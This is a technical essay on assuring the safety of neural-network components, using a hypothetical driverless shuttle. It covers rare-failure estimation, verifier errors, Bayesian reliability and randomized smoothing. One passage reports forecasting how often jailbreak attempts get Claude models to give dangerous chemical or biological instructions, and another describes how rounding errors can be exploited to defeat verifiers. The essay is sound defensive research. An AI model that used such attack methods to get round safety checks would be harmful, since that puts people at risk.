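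Such a zero means only that this search would have produced an estimate below the minimum. In one experiment the minimum was e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹, and no amount of sampling could support that as a limit on the true probability. Suppose the shuttle's component ignores people carrying a certain striped umbrella but brakes well for everyone else. The near misses would lead the search towards dark clothes and poor light, but not towards the umbrella. Webb and colleagues warn that the method may overlook very rare failures, and this omission matters most if users search for such failures.

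### Rare outputs of small language models

Splitting is harder to apply to text, because a word can't change by a small amount. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared other methods on a task where they could find the right answers. They gave random text to three small language models, with one, two and four layers, and used each method to estimate how often a particular token (a word or part of a word) would be the model's top prediction for what comes next. The text came from eight distributions, such as random hexadecimal characters, or "He screamed:" followed by random capital letters.

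Wu and Hilton ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) inputs from each distribution to establish the true probabilities. They chose target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They gave each estimation method a budget of roughly 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs, so that ordinary sampling would almost never produce the target.

They tried two kinds of importance sampling. One sampled individual tokens more often if they tended to raise the target's score. The other changed one token at a time in a random walk that favoured inputs with a high score for the target, so it could find tokens that raise the score only in combination.

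Two other methods use the model's activations and don't require finding an input that produces the target. The simpler one fits a bell curve to the difference between the target's score and the highest score, then uses the curve to estimate how likely the target is to score highest. The other splits each set of final activations into two parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real cases into 4.3 billion artificial ones, but the estimate is accurate only if the two parts are independent.

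Wu and Hilton scored each estimate e of a true probability t by the loss t/e − ln(t/e) − 1, which is zero when the estimate is exact. The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high.

| Method | Average loss, one layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same best guess for every token | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Recombined activations | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
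| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best after Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities. They made this adjustment because many of the estimates were zero, which this loss can't handle. An engineer could not do the same for a real system, because the true probabilities are what the engineer is trying to estimate.

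They also describe a case in which importance sampling fails. SHA-256 is a function that scrambles any input into a 256-bit code, and nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen code. If a model computed SHA-256, importance sampling would almost certainly estimate the probability of any particular code as zero. Treating the output as random would give a sensible estimate of about 2⁻²⁵⁶.

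*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison on the same three models without adjusting the estimates. It also added a form of splitting that works on the final activations instead of the text. Activations are numbers, so they can change by small amounts. The method moves 2,000 sets of activations through rising thresholds for the difference between the target's score and the highest other score, until the target scores highest. It keeps the activations realistic by using a probability distribution fitted to those from 65,536 ordinary inputs.

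Their new scoring rule stays finite when an estimate is zero. For an estimate e of a true probability t, the penalty is

∫ (u − t)(u + ε)^(−α) du, integrated from u = t to u = e.

The small number ε prevents an infinite penalty, and α controls how much worse it is to guess too low than too high. Parulekar and Liu then rescale the penalty so that a tenfold error counts about equally at 10⁻⁹ and at 10⁻⁵. With α = 1.5 and a negligible ε, the penalty is 16 whether an estimate is a hundred times too low or a hundred times too high. With α = 2, the rule becomes Wu and Hilton's loss, and the penalty is 94 for the low estimate and 3.6 for the high one.

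| Model | Splitting, α = 1.5 | Recombined activations, α = 1.5 | Splitting, α = 2 | Recombined activations, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 17.3 | 67.3 | 670 | 7.9 |
| Two layers | 50.8 | 53.7 | 20,500 | 2,017 |
| Four layers | 27.6 | 47.0 | 4,547 | 857 |

The ranking reverses because the two methods make different errors. Splitting is closer to the truth overall but sometimes gives an estimate that is far too low, which α = 2 penalizes heavily. Recombining activations usually overestimates. Both kinds of importance sampling did worse than either method on average, because without the adjustment their estimates of zero worsened their scores.

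Penalizing underestimates more than overestimates makes sense for a safety argument, and this favours the estimates from recombined activations. But even these are not upper limits. On hexadecimal text with the two-layer model, their average penalty at α = 2 was about 14,600. An estimate a billion times too high would incur a penalty of only about 20, so some of the estimates must have been far too low.

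The worst errors from splitting seem to come from the fitted distribution. Parulekar and Liu tested this on 12 tokens with hexadecimal text. When they used bell curves, which make extreme activations very rare, 11 of the 12 estimates were at least a thousand times too low. With their usual distribution, which allows more extreme values, only one was that low. An engineer who didn't know the true probabilities would have no direct way to tell which distribution to trust.

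The true probabilities are themselves uncertain for the rarest tokens. A token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times in 4.3 billion samples, so the standard error is nearly half the estimated probability. When Parulekar and Liu left out the least reliable cases, splitting no longer consistently beat recombined activations at α = 1.5.

### Forecasting from the worst cases in a sample

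A developer may have tested a thousand queries without a failure and want to know how bad the worst of a million will be. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast this from the queries that came closest to failure. They measure the probability p that each query produces a specified harmful output, and turn it into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p).

Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives some reason to expect a straight line among the highest scores:

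ln S(ψ) = aψ + b.

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to queries rarer than any in the sample.

Suppose that the worst query in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶ of producing the harmful output, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent, ignoring its minus sign, has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the line is straight, the exponent shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in the number of queries. The worst query in 10,000 would have a probability of about 0.002, the worst in 100,000 about 0.017, and the worst in a million about 0.065.

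The method was tested on attempts to get four Claude models to give instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, it forecast the highest success probability of any single query in a set of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 powers of ten), so some forecasts must have been much further off.

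Most of these tests used the probability of one exact sentence, which is quick to calculate. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled complete answers and counted any that contained a key term, such as an ingredient. The average error in that test was only a factor of about 1.5. No test extended the forecast by more than a factor of 1,000, and all drew the sample and the later queries from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues leave uncertainty estimates for the forecasts to future work.

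*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) describes three sources of error in these forecasts. Chance variation among the highest scores usually makes the forecast too high. If the true relationship is curved, the forecast can be wrong in either direction. If the sample lacks a rare, dangerous kind of input, the forecast tends to be too low. The shuttle's fallen branches are an example, because near misses with pedestrians provide little evidence about how the component responds to a branch.

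Schwarzer and Niekum used real user prompts marked as toxic to forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models they tried. In one case, which they picked to show a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts for another 2,050, only about eight times as many, was too low by a factor of about 60.

Their remedy is to retrain the model to make its worst failures easier to forecast. In two artificial test settings, this reduced the forecasts' squared error by factors of 14 to 60. The retraining relies on a large set of inputs, so it can't be expected to help with kinds of input that are also missing from that set.

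### From an estimate to an upper limit

An estimate is a best guess, and the true probability may be higher or lower, whereas a confidence bound is an upper limit. The difference matters most when nobody has seen a failure.

| Method | Result if it reaches no failure | What an upper limit would require |
|---|---|---|
| Direct testing | A limit of about 3/n after n demands | Valid tests |
| Importance sampling | Zero | Grounds for ruling out failures in conditions that Q rarely produces |
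| Multilevel splitting | Zero, once the stopping rule applies | Grounds for believing that near misses lead to every kind of failure |
| Recombined activations | Often a positive number | A limit on the error from treating the parts as independent |
| Extrapolation from the worst cases | A positive number | A straight line beyond the sample, and a sample that includes every dangerous kind of input |

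The 2,000 simulated motorway encounters gave an estimate of 5 × 10⁻⁸. The 1,000 dusk encounters measure the dusk misses well, but only the 1,000 ordinary encounters test for other kinds of failure. By the zero-failure rule, 1,000 successes can only support an upper limit of 3 × 10⁻³, which is 60,000 times the estimate. To lower that limit to the target of 10⁻⁷, the engineers would need at least 30 million ordinary encounters, so importance sampling would not have reduced the amount of testing needed.

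They could set a much lower limit if they could rule out misses in ordinary encounters on other grounds, such as a proof. The dusk results alone would then give a 95% limit of about 6 × 10⁻⁸, which meets the target. This also assumes that dusk encounters make up one in a million encounters.

When engineers repeat a splitting search, the spread of the results can understate the error. Parulekar and Liu ran their method five times on each of 264 targets. Differences between runs accounted for at most 1.2% of the variance in the errors, so the runs agreed closely even when they were all wrong. A margin of error around a line fitted to the worst cases has the same weakness, since it covers chance variation but not a trend that bends away from the line or a missing kind of input. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not as certified bounds.

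Engineers can more easily use these methods to show that a component is too dangerous, because every miss they find counts as evidence. Suppose dusk encounters were one in 100,000 instead of one in a million. The same 50 misses would then show, with 95% confidence, that the failure probability is at least about 4 × 10⁻⁷, four times the target. If the simulation is realistic, half an hour would be enough to reject the component, while accepting one by direct testing at the same speed would take nearly a year.

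## How much doubt does a proof leave?

A proof that rules out M1, a braking command outside the permitted range, would save the shuttle's engineers a test on 300,000 encounters. But the proof is about a mathematical model of the network, and the shuttle runs a program on a chip. M1 could still occur in service for any of five reasons:

- The specification allows something dangerous.
- The component receives an input outside the set that the proof covers.
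- The verifier made a mistake.
- The chip's arithmetic differs from the mathematics in the proof.
- Someone changed the network after the proof.

### Wrong specifications, unexpected inputs and changed networks

M1's specification depends on one number, the hardest braking the designers permit. If they chose it for seated passengers and the shuttle also carries standing ones, a component that satisfies the specification can still throw people to the floor. When Katz and colleagues checked the aircraft networks, a failed proof revealed one faulty specification, but such faults are much harder to notice when the proof succeeds.

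Littlewood and Rushby mention an example from conventional software, the 2008 accident of an Airbus A330 near Learmonth, Australia. A poor algorithm for discarding false spikes in a sensor's readings caused the accident, so a proof that the program followed the algorithm would not have prevented it. Bloomfield and Rushby add that many of the worst recent failures, including the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, came wholly or partly from unforeseen interactions between parts that met their own requirements.

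Unexpected inputs are a smaller problem for M1, because its proof covers every image with legal pixel values. An image could still fall outside that set if, for example, the camera software started sending brightness on a scale from 0 to 255 to a network that expects 0 to 1. A few lines of ordinary code can reject such images. Unexpected inputs are a bigger problem for proofs with narrower assumptions, such as Julian and Kochenderfer's limits on how aircraft manoeuvre.

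A proof also applies to only one set of weights. In the small network with two ReLUs, the output never exceeds 1, but raising the weight on h₁ from 1 to 1.6 lets the output reach 1.6, above the permitted 1.5. Changes to the weights are routine. Zhao, Salako and colleagues note in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) that developers typically update driverless cars during road testing. Engineers also change the weights when they compress a network to fit a small chip.

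The shuttle can catch accidental changes by comparing a digital fingerprint of its network file with that of the verified file every time it starts. After a deliberate change, the engineers have to run the verifier again. This is easy for M1 if the network clips its own output, because the proof then depends only on that last step, and retraining the rest of the network doesn't affect the proof.

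### Wrong answers from verifiers

The 2026 verification competition recorded wrong answers from eight of its 13 tools.

| Tool | Place | Problems solved | Wrong answers or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 3,164 | 1 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 2,637 | 94 |
| CORA | 6 | 1,776 | 1 |
| SuperSimple | 9 | 1,551 | 14 |
| ACT | 10 | 1,558 | 10 |
| nnenum | 11 | 1,378 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 12 | 559 | 2 |
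| Agate | 13 | 254 | 955 |

As Ladner and colleagues label them, these counts include cases where a tool failed to supply a counterexample, so they are not counts of false proofs. Agate is an early prototype, and its developer reports that a last-minute bug made its counterexamples invalid. An invalid counterexample does little harm, because an engineer who runs the network on it will discover the mistake at once.

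A false proof is more dangerous than a false counterexample because it gives the engineer no input to run through the network. When two tools disagree, the competition's organisers accept the reported violation only if its counterexample is valid. A false proof can therefore go unnoticed if no tool finds a counterexample. To expose more false proofs, the competition includes 60 problems, built on networks with hidden counterexamples, to test the verifiers themselves.

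A tool can also report that a property holds without having proved it. SobolBox samples many inputs, estimates the range of the outputs, and reports that the property holds if this range contains no violation. Its developer acknowledges that these answers are not sound. SobolBox gave 204 of them in the main track. An engineer who looked only at the result would not know that it was based on samples.

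A tool that uses a sound method can still prove the wrong statement if it misreads the specification. The older version of the specification language had no standard parser (the code that reads a specification), so each team wrote its own, and the tools differed slightly in what they accepted. The new version has a formal grammar and shared parsers.

### When rounding breaks a proof

Most verifiers reason about exact numbers, but computers round. Near 100 million, the numbers that the common 32-bit format can represent are 8 apart. Suppose a network adds 100 million to a value x between 0 and 1, then subtracts 100 million again. The exact result is x, but on the chip the sum rounds to 100 million, so the result is always 0.

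Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021) that rounding errors can invalidate the results of real verifiers. For image classifiers that a verifier had declared robust, they found images within the verified noise limit that the networks misclassified when run in ordinary computer arithmetic. They also built networks specifically to make another verifier give wrong results.

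Rounding errors in an ordinary network are tiny, so they usually matter only when an output is very close to its limit. Engineers can therefore prove a slightly stricter limit than they need, leaving a margin larger than any possible rounding error. A verifier can also round its own lower bounds down and upper bounds up. PyRAT, which came third in the competition, does this when it runs on a CPU.

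The clipped version of M1 is safer still. Rounding to the nearest number can't move a result past a value the chip can store, so the command stays between 0 and B if the chip can store both exactly. The exception is "not a number", a special value produced by operations such as subtracting infinity from infinity. Some implementations of ReLU pass this value on to the output, and a proof about real numbers doesn't cover it.

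Rounding also makes the competition hard to judge. In earlier years, the organisers accepted counterexamples that broke the rules by no more than a small tolerance. One tool could then correctly prove that no noise up to 0.01 changed a decision, while another earned points for a counterexample with noise of 0.010001.

In 2026 the counterexample's input had to satisfy the specification exactly. The organisers then ran the network on it with a fixed version of standard software. If the output violated the property exactly, the counterexample was valid and could show that another tool's proof was wrong. If the output came within 10⁻⁴ of a violation, the tool still earned full points, but its answer didn't count against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the standard software also rounds, so the verdict on a borderline case may depend on the software version and the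 machine.

### Proofs that a small program can check

A counterexample is easy to check, whichever tool found it. Researchers are trying to make proofs equally easy to check by having the verifier output the steps of its proof for a separate, much simpler program to check.

For the small network, the proof that y never exceeds 1.5 could consist of three inequalities:

h₁ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2

h₂ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2

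x₁ ≤ 1.

The checker confirms that each of the first two inequalities is a valid upper limit on its ReLU. It only needs to compare the line with the ReLU at the two ends of the range, because a ReLU's graph never rises above the straight line joining two of its points. It then adds the two inequalities, which gives y ≤ x₁ + 0.5, and applies the third to get y ≤ 1.5. The verifier had to search for these lines, but the checker only does arithmetic, and it can use exact fractions to avoid rounding.

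If the verifier split the problem, the checker must check every piece and confirm that the pieces together cover all the inputs. This can take a long time. Verifying one property of the aircraft networks took about 1.5 million splits.

With a checker of this kind, people can trust a short program that they can inspect instead of tens of thousands of lines of fast, frequently changing code. But it can't check whether 1.5 was the right limit, whether the shuttle runs the same network, or whether the shuttle's chip rounds differently. Someone also has to check that the inequalities describe the network in the file. Ladner and colleagues say that requiring such proofs from every tool is a longer-term goal for the competition.

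### Perfection and correctness

An assessor must decide what the proof is supposed to guarantee before quantifying the remaining doubt. Littlewood and Rushby call a system *perfect* if it will never suffer a critical failure, however long it operates. A system is *correct* if it meets its written specification. A system can have either property without the other. A component that brakes 0.1% harder than the specification allows is incorrect, but it is still perfect if the extra braking could not hurt anyone. A component can also be correct but not perfect, if it obeys a limit that the specification sets too high.

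A verifier proves that a component meets its specification, but passengers need the component to be perfect. The proof doubt d for failure mode M1 is the probability that the component is not perfect with respect to M1, so it includes doubt about the specification as well as about the proof.

Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, describe two advantages of claiming perfection with a stated probability. The claim limits the risk over a system's whole life. If the proof doubt for M1 is 1%, the chance that the shuttle will ever send a forbidden command is at most 1%, even over millions of demands. Like any correctness claim, the claim also doesn't depend on the operating distribution.

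However, the claim gives no limit on how often a flawed component would fail. Strigini and Povyakalo imagine aircraft software with a 90% chance of being free of dangerous faults. Few people would want to board if, in the other 10% of cases, the software could cause a catastrophe on one flight in a hundred.

### From doubt to a failure probability

M1's target is 10⁻⁵ per demand. With a proof doubt of 1%, the assessor is already 99% confident that M1 meets it, because a perfect component has a failure probability of zero. But if the proof is wrong, the component might fail on every demand. The assessor's probability that the next demand fails, averaged over everything the assessor is unsure about, could then be as high as

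0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 10⁻².

This average is called the expected failure probability. Here it can be a thousand times M1's target, even though the assessor is 99% sure the target is met.

Tests help because a component that fails on every demand would fail the first one. Suppose a flawed component fails on each demand with probability p. It then has a chance of (1 − p)ⁿ of passing n independent tests, whereas a perfect component always passes. By Bayes' rule, the expected failure probability after n successes is

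d × p(1 − p)ⁿ / [1 − d + d(1 − p)ⁿ].

The assessor doesn't know p, so in conservative Bayesian inference they use whichever value gives the worst result. The results below are for M1, with d = 1% and the 2,995 successful demands that M2's test requires anyway.

| Failure probability of a flawed component | Chance that it passes 2,995 tests | Expected failure probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
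| 10⁻² | Less than one in a trillion | Negligible |
| 10⁻³ | 5% | 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 37% | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻⁴ | 74% | 7.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 97% | 9.7 × 10⁻⁸ |

The worst flaw is one that causes failures at an intermediate rate. The tests will almost certainly expose a flaw that often causes failures, and although they will probably miss one that rarely does, it also does less harm.

When d is small, the denominator is close to 1, so the worst value of p is approximately the one that maximises p(1 − p)ⁿ. Setting the derivative to zero gives p = 1/(n + 1). The chance of passing all n tests is then about 1/e, or 37%, where e is approximately 2.718. The worst-case expected failure probability is therefore about

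d / (e × n).

For M1 this is 0.01 / (2.718 × 2,995), or about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, roughly an eighth of the 10⁻⁵ target. About 370 tests would have been enough to meet the target, or about 3,900 if the doubt about the proof were 10% instead of 1%.

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues developed this method in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (2011). They proved that spreading the doubt over several values of p can't make the result worse. They calculated that 10% doubt and 1,000 successful tests give an expected failure probability of at most 3.9 × 10⁻⁵. The approximate formula gives 3.7 × 10⁻⁵.

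The work grew out of the licensing of the Sizewell B nuclear power station. The target for its software was relaxed from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ because experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported the stricter figure. Some seem to have argued that since they were fairly confident of 10⁻⁴, they could safely treat 10⁻³ as certain. Bishop and colleagues show that without tests, this argument requires 99.91% confidence in 10⁻⁴. They also show that if the assessor gives no probability to perfection and states only confidence in some limit, successful tests can never bring the worst case below that limit.

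Assuming that a flawed component always fails is the most pessimistic choice before any tests, but after a single success it implies that the component is perfect. Treating every value of p as equally likely is nearly as misleading. With 1% doubt and 2,995 successes, it gives M1 an expected failure probability of 1.1 × 10⁻⁹, about a thousand times lower than the worst case. Strigini and Povyakalo warn against this assumption because it seems cautious at first but becomes optimistic after a few successes.

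The worst case also depends on the question. If an operator wants to know how likely M1 is to occur at least once in the next year, or 36,500 demands, the worst flaw is one that causes M1 about once in 14,000 demands, and the chance is at most about 0.75%. If the question is instead how likely the component is to be perfect, the worst flaw is one too rare for any practical test to reveal. Successful tests can't rule out such a flaw, so the proof doubt stays at 1%, although they do limit the harm a flaw is likely to do.

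### The tests must be able to reveal the failure

The engineers can reuse M2's 2,995 demands for M1 only if the test would have exposed a forbidden command. If the testers recorded only whether the shuttle stopped in time, a command that braked too hard would have counted as a success, so they need to record every command. They also need to run the network on the shuttle's own chip, because a test on an office computer may not reproduce the chip's rounding.

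Comparing each command with the permitted maximum is still not enough. If the specification sets the maximum too high, the test will have the same fault as the proof. To find it, testers have to measure how hard the shuttle actually brakes and whether standing passengers can keep their balance.

These details strongly affect the result. Suppose a tenth of the proof doubt, or 0.1%, concerns flaws that the tests can't reveal. Those flaws might cause a failure on every demand, so the expected failure probability could be 10⁻³, a hundred times M1's target, no matter how many tests succeed.

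The assessor can reduce this figure by arguing that even a flawed component could not fail that often. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, do this for a new system, such as an aircraft. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that a catastrophe happens on at most one flight in a billion, and certain that it happens on at most one in a thousand. The expected probability of a catastrophe on the next flight could then be as high as

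0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵.

Nearly all of this risk comes from the 1% chance that the claim is wrong. Halving that chance would almost halve the risk, whereas proving a rate lower than one in a billion would barely reduce it.

The formula d/(e × n) also assumes that the tests are independent and follow the operating distribution. If outcomes cluster, 2,995 successes may provide only as much evidence as far fewer independent successes, as they do for M2.

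### What prior confidence does for driverless cars

A similar method applies when nobody can claim that a system is perfect. Under the zero-failure rule, driverless cars need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are as safe as human drivers. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) ask how prior confidence would change that distance.

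They assume that the developers aimed for a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers, and that an assessor has some confidence θ, before any road testing, that they achieved it. In the worst case, a good car only just meets the developers' goal and a bad one is only just worse than a human driver, which makes the two as hard as possible to tell apart. With no deaths, their result works out at approximately

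n = ln[ (c/(1 − c)) × ((1 − θ)/θ) ] / (p − ε),

where n is the number of miles, c is the required confidence, p is the human death rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile, and ε is the developers' goal of 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰.

| Confidence before road testing | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

The first and third distances are Zhao and colleagues' own, and the other two follow from the formula. An assessor who starts undecided needs about as many miles as the zero-failure rule requires, while one who is already 95% confident needs none. Much therefore depends on where that confidence comes from. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come mainly from simple, conventional safety systems that can stop the car when its learned components fail, since engineers can verify such systems more easily.

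No distance driven would support a claim that the death rate is below the developers' goal, because the assessor has expressed no confidence in any lower rate. Zhao and colleagues also assume that the rate can't be lower than 10⁻¹⁵ deaths per mile, since a tyre can burst however good the software is.

Zhao and colleagues (2020) extend the method to cars that receive a major software update or move to another country. The assessor has to state beliefs about how the old and new failure rates are related, so that miles driven before the change can still count as evidence.

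### Where the doubt could come from

An assessor could estimate an upper limit on the proof doubt for M1 by adding up the probabilities of each way the proof could fail. The limit holds even if the causes are related. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| Reason that M1 could still occur | Probability | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| The permitted maximum is too high | 0.5% | Braking trials with standing passengers |
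| An image falls outside the proved set | 0.1% | Code that rejects illegal pixel values |
| The verifier is wrong | 0.1% | A proof that a small program can check |
| The chip's arithmetic breaks the proof | 0.2% | A safety margin, and tests on the chip |
| The shuttle runs a different network | 0.1% | Comparing fingerprints at every start |
| Total | 1.0% | |

With these numbers, a flawless verifier would reduce the proof doubt only from 1% to 0.9%. Half of the doubt concerns the specification, which no verifier can check.

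The numbers are hard to justify. The competition provides a little evidence about verifiers. α,β-CROWN had one wrong answer or missing counterexample for more than 3,000 correct answers, while NeuralSAT had about one for every 28. But the competition's problems are not a random sample of what engineers want to prove, and nobody knows how many false proofs went undetected. There are no comparable figures for the other rows.

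For conventional software, Strigini and Povyakalo suggest two sources of evidence. An organisation may have built a series of similar products that turned out to be free of faults, or it may know roughly how many faults its products contain before verification and what share of them its checks usually catch. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues develop the first idea in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, using the operating experience of earlier systems.

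Neither operating history nor expert judgement is fully reliable. A product that has run for years without failing may still contain a fault that nothing has triggered. Strigini and Povyakalo propose treating such products as having a failure probability very close to zero instead of exactly zero, which is enough for many predictions. Expert judgement is a weak substitute for operating history. Strigini and Povyakalo note that people estimate probabilities well when they make many predictions and soon learn the results, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. Safety experts see few systems and may never learn the true failure probabilities of those systems.

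Learned components make this harder. No organisation has a long service record for networks that were proved safe in some respect. Records of conventional software are a poor guide, because careful programmers aim to write fault-free software, whereas nobody expects training to produce a fault-free network. Bloomfield and Rushby, who doubt that learned components can be assured on their own, consider proposals for "guaranteed safe AI" speculative.

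Their objection seems strongest for failure modes like M2, where engineers would have to understand how the network recognises obstacles. M1 concerns only the range of one output, and if the network clips its own commands, the proof has one simple step. An assessor could reasonably compare that step with conventional code and ignore the rest of the network. A proof about millions of ReLUs has no such precedent, and 1% doubt could be far too low.

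Safety claims for conventional systems have a mixed record as well. In the talk *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) said that the expensive analyses behind claims of extremely rare accidents are often wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini want companies and regulators to collect data on how often such claims fail and by how much. Until they do, an assessor can calculate the worst-case expected failure probability for several values of the proof doubt, d. With 2,995 successful tests that can reveal M1, this probability stays below the target of 10⁻⁵ as long as d is below about 7–8%.

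### After a failure

A single forbidden command would show that the component is not perfect, and the argument would no longer hold. Because the assessor has made no claim about how often a flawed component fails, the worst case after one failure is a component that fails almost every time. Strigini and Povyakalo regard it as realistic that one failure would invalidate the argument. When a design fault causes a failure in a system that engineers believed had none, operators normally withdraw the system until they have found the fault.

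*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) extends the method to systems that have failed during testing. The assessor divides the possible failure probabilities into several ranges and states how likely each range is. For M1, the assessor might assign 99% to perfection, 0.9% to a failure probability between zero and 10⁻⁷, 0.09% to one between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶, and 0.01% to anything higher. The paper derives the worst case for any number of ranges, successes and failures.

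A failure rules out perfection, so the 99% no longer counts. The 0.9% for the lowest range of failure rates no longer counts either, because in the worst case a component in that range fails so rarely that it is practically perfect, and the failure rules it out too. The 0.09% for the middle range still counts, because even the best component in that range fails about once in ten million demands, and a single failure can't rule it out. Further successes can then gradually restore confidence that the component rarely fails, which no number of successes could do without the middle range.

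This caution requires many more tests. In one example, an assessor wants about 99% confidence that the next 46 demands will all succeed. If the assessor starts by treating every failure probability as equally likely, this takes 4,602 demands with no failures, or 9,229 if one fails. If the assessor keeps only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges, and assumes the worst case within them, the numbers rise to 46,861 and 52,320. At 100 demands a day, the shuttle would need more than a year to reach either of these larger numbers.

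## What can be claimed when a proof covers only some inputs?

A proof about failure mode M3, in which small sensor noise changes a decision, covers one recorded image and images very close to it. The shuttle will almost never see those images again. But if the recorded images are a random sample from real use, the share that a verifier can certify gives a statistical estimate of the share it could certify among images nobody has recorded.

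### Certified inputs as a sample

Suppose the engineers draw 1,000 inputs from the operating distribution, one image from each of 1,000 encounters. The verifier certifies 960 of them. For the other 40, it finds a counterexample or runs out of time.

The uncertified share is 4% in the sample but could be higher in real use. Its 97.5% upper bound is the share u at which a sample of 1,000 would contain 40 or fewer uncertified inputs only 2.5% of the time:

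Σ C(1000, i) uⁱ (1 − u)¹⁰⁰⁰⁻ⁱ = 0.025, summed from i = 0 to 40.

This gives u ≈ 5.4%. M3 can occur only on uncertified inputs, so

P(M3) = P(uncertified) × P(M3 | uncertified).

To meet the target of 10⁻³, the second factor must be at most 0.001 / 0.054, or about 1.85%. At 97.5% confidence, the zero-failure rule requires

ln 0.025 / ln(1 − 0.0185) ≈ 198 tests,

or about 200. In each test, the engineers take a different uncertified input, add noise like the sensor's, and check that the decision stays the same. Each of the two bounds has at most a 2.5% chance of being wrong, so the engineers can claim 10⁻³ with 95% confidence overall. Testing M3 directly on all inputs would take 2,995 tests.

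But only about one input in 25 is uncertified, so finding 200 such inputs takes about 5,000 draws, including the first 1,000. This is more than the direct test requires.

A better plan is to draw 2,995 inputs, run the verifier on all of them, and test only the 120 or so that it can't certify. A certified input would pass any noise test, so the engineers can count it as a success without running one. This reduces the number of noise tests but not the number of inputs they have to draw. If the uncertified inputs also pass, the ordinary zero-failure rule supports the claim that the failure probability is at most 10⁻³, with 95% confidence.

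That saving matters little if a computer can add the noise, because one run of the network takes far less time than a proof. The proofs' main advantage is that they cover the worst noise within the limit, whereas tests cover only the kind of noise the engineers add. If a new camera produces a different pattern of noise within the same limit, the certificates remain valid and the engineers need to retest only the uncertified inputs. Even without noise tests, the original 960 certificates support the claim that M3's probability is below 5.4%, whatever the pattern of noise.

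The 5.4% still depends on the operating distribution. Snow could produce many more images that the verifier can't certify, although it wouldn't invalidate any certificate.

### Certificates from a vote

Many networks are too large for a verifier. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes a way to certify decisions from a network of any size, but the method changes the component. The new component runs the network on many copies of each image, each with its own random noise, and takes the most common answer.

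Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ in every pixel value, and the network would brake for a share p of all possible noisy copies, where p is more than half. The theorem says that the majority stays in favour of braking for every change to the image smaller than

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point with a share p of the area under a standard bell curve to its left. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values.

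The proof is based on the worst case, the network whose majority vote would flip after the smallest change to the image. Changing the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, and the worst-case network brakes for every image on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to that shift. If a share p of the cloud lies on the braking side, the boundary is σΦ⁻¹(p) from the cloud's centre, and the majority changes only when the centre reaches it. No other network with the same p can lose its majority after a smaller shift, so the theorem requires no information about the network's internals.

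Nobody can calculate p exactly for a real network, so engineers estimate it from a sample. If 99,000 of 100,000 copies lead to braking, p is at least 98.9% with 99.9% confidence, and the radius is about 2.29σ. If all 100,000 do, p is at least 99.993% by the zero-failure rule, and the radius is about 3.81σ, the largest that a sample of this size can support at 99.9% confidence.

| Part of the argument | Basis | Remaining doubt |
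|---|---|---|
| The radius for a given p | Proof | Errors in the proof or the computer's arithmetic |
| The value of p for one image | 100,000 noisy copies | At most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius |
| The decision in service | A smaller vote, such as 100 copies | The vote may be inconclusive or, rarely, give the wrong majority |
| The share of images that can be certified | A sample from real use | The sample may be unlucky or unrepresentative |

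The 0.1% error chance is as large as M3's whole allowance. The engineers could reduce it to 0.001%, which would shrink the largest possible radius only from 3.81σ to 3.68σ.

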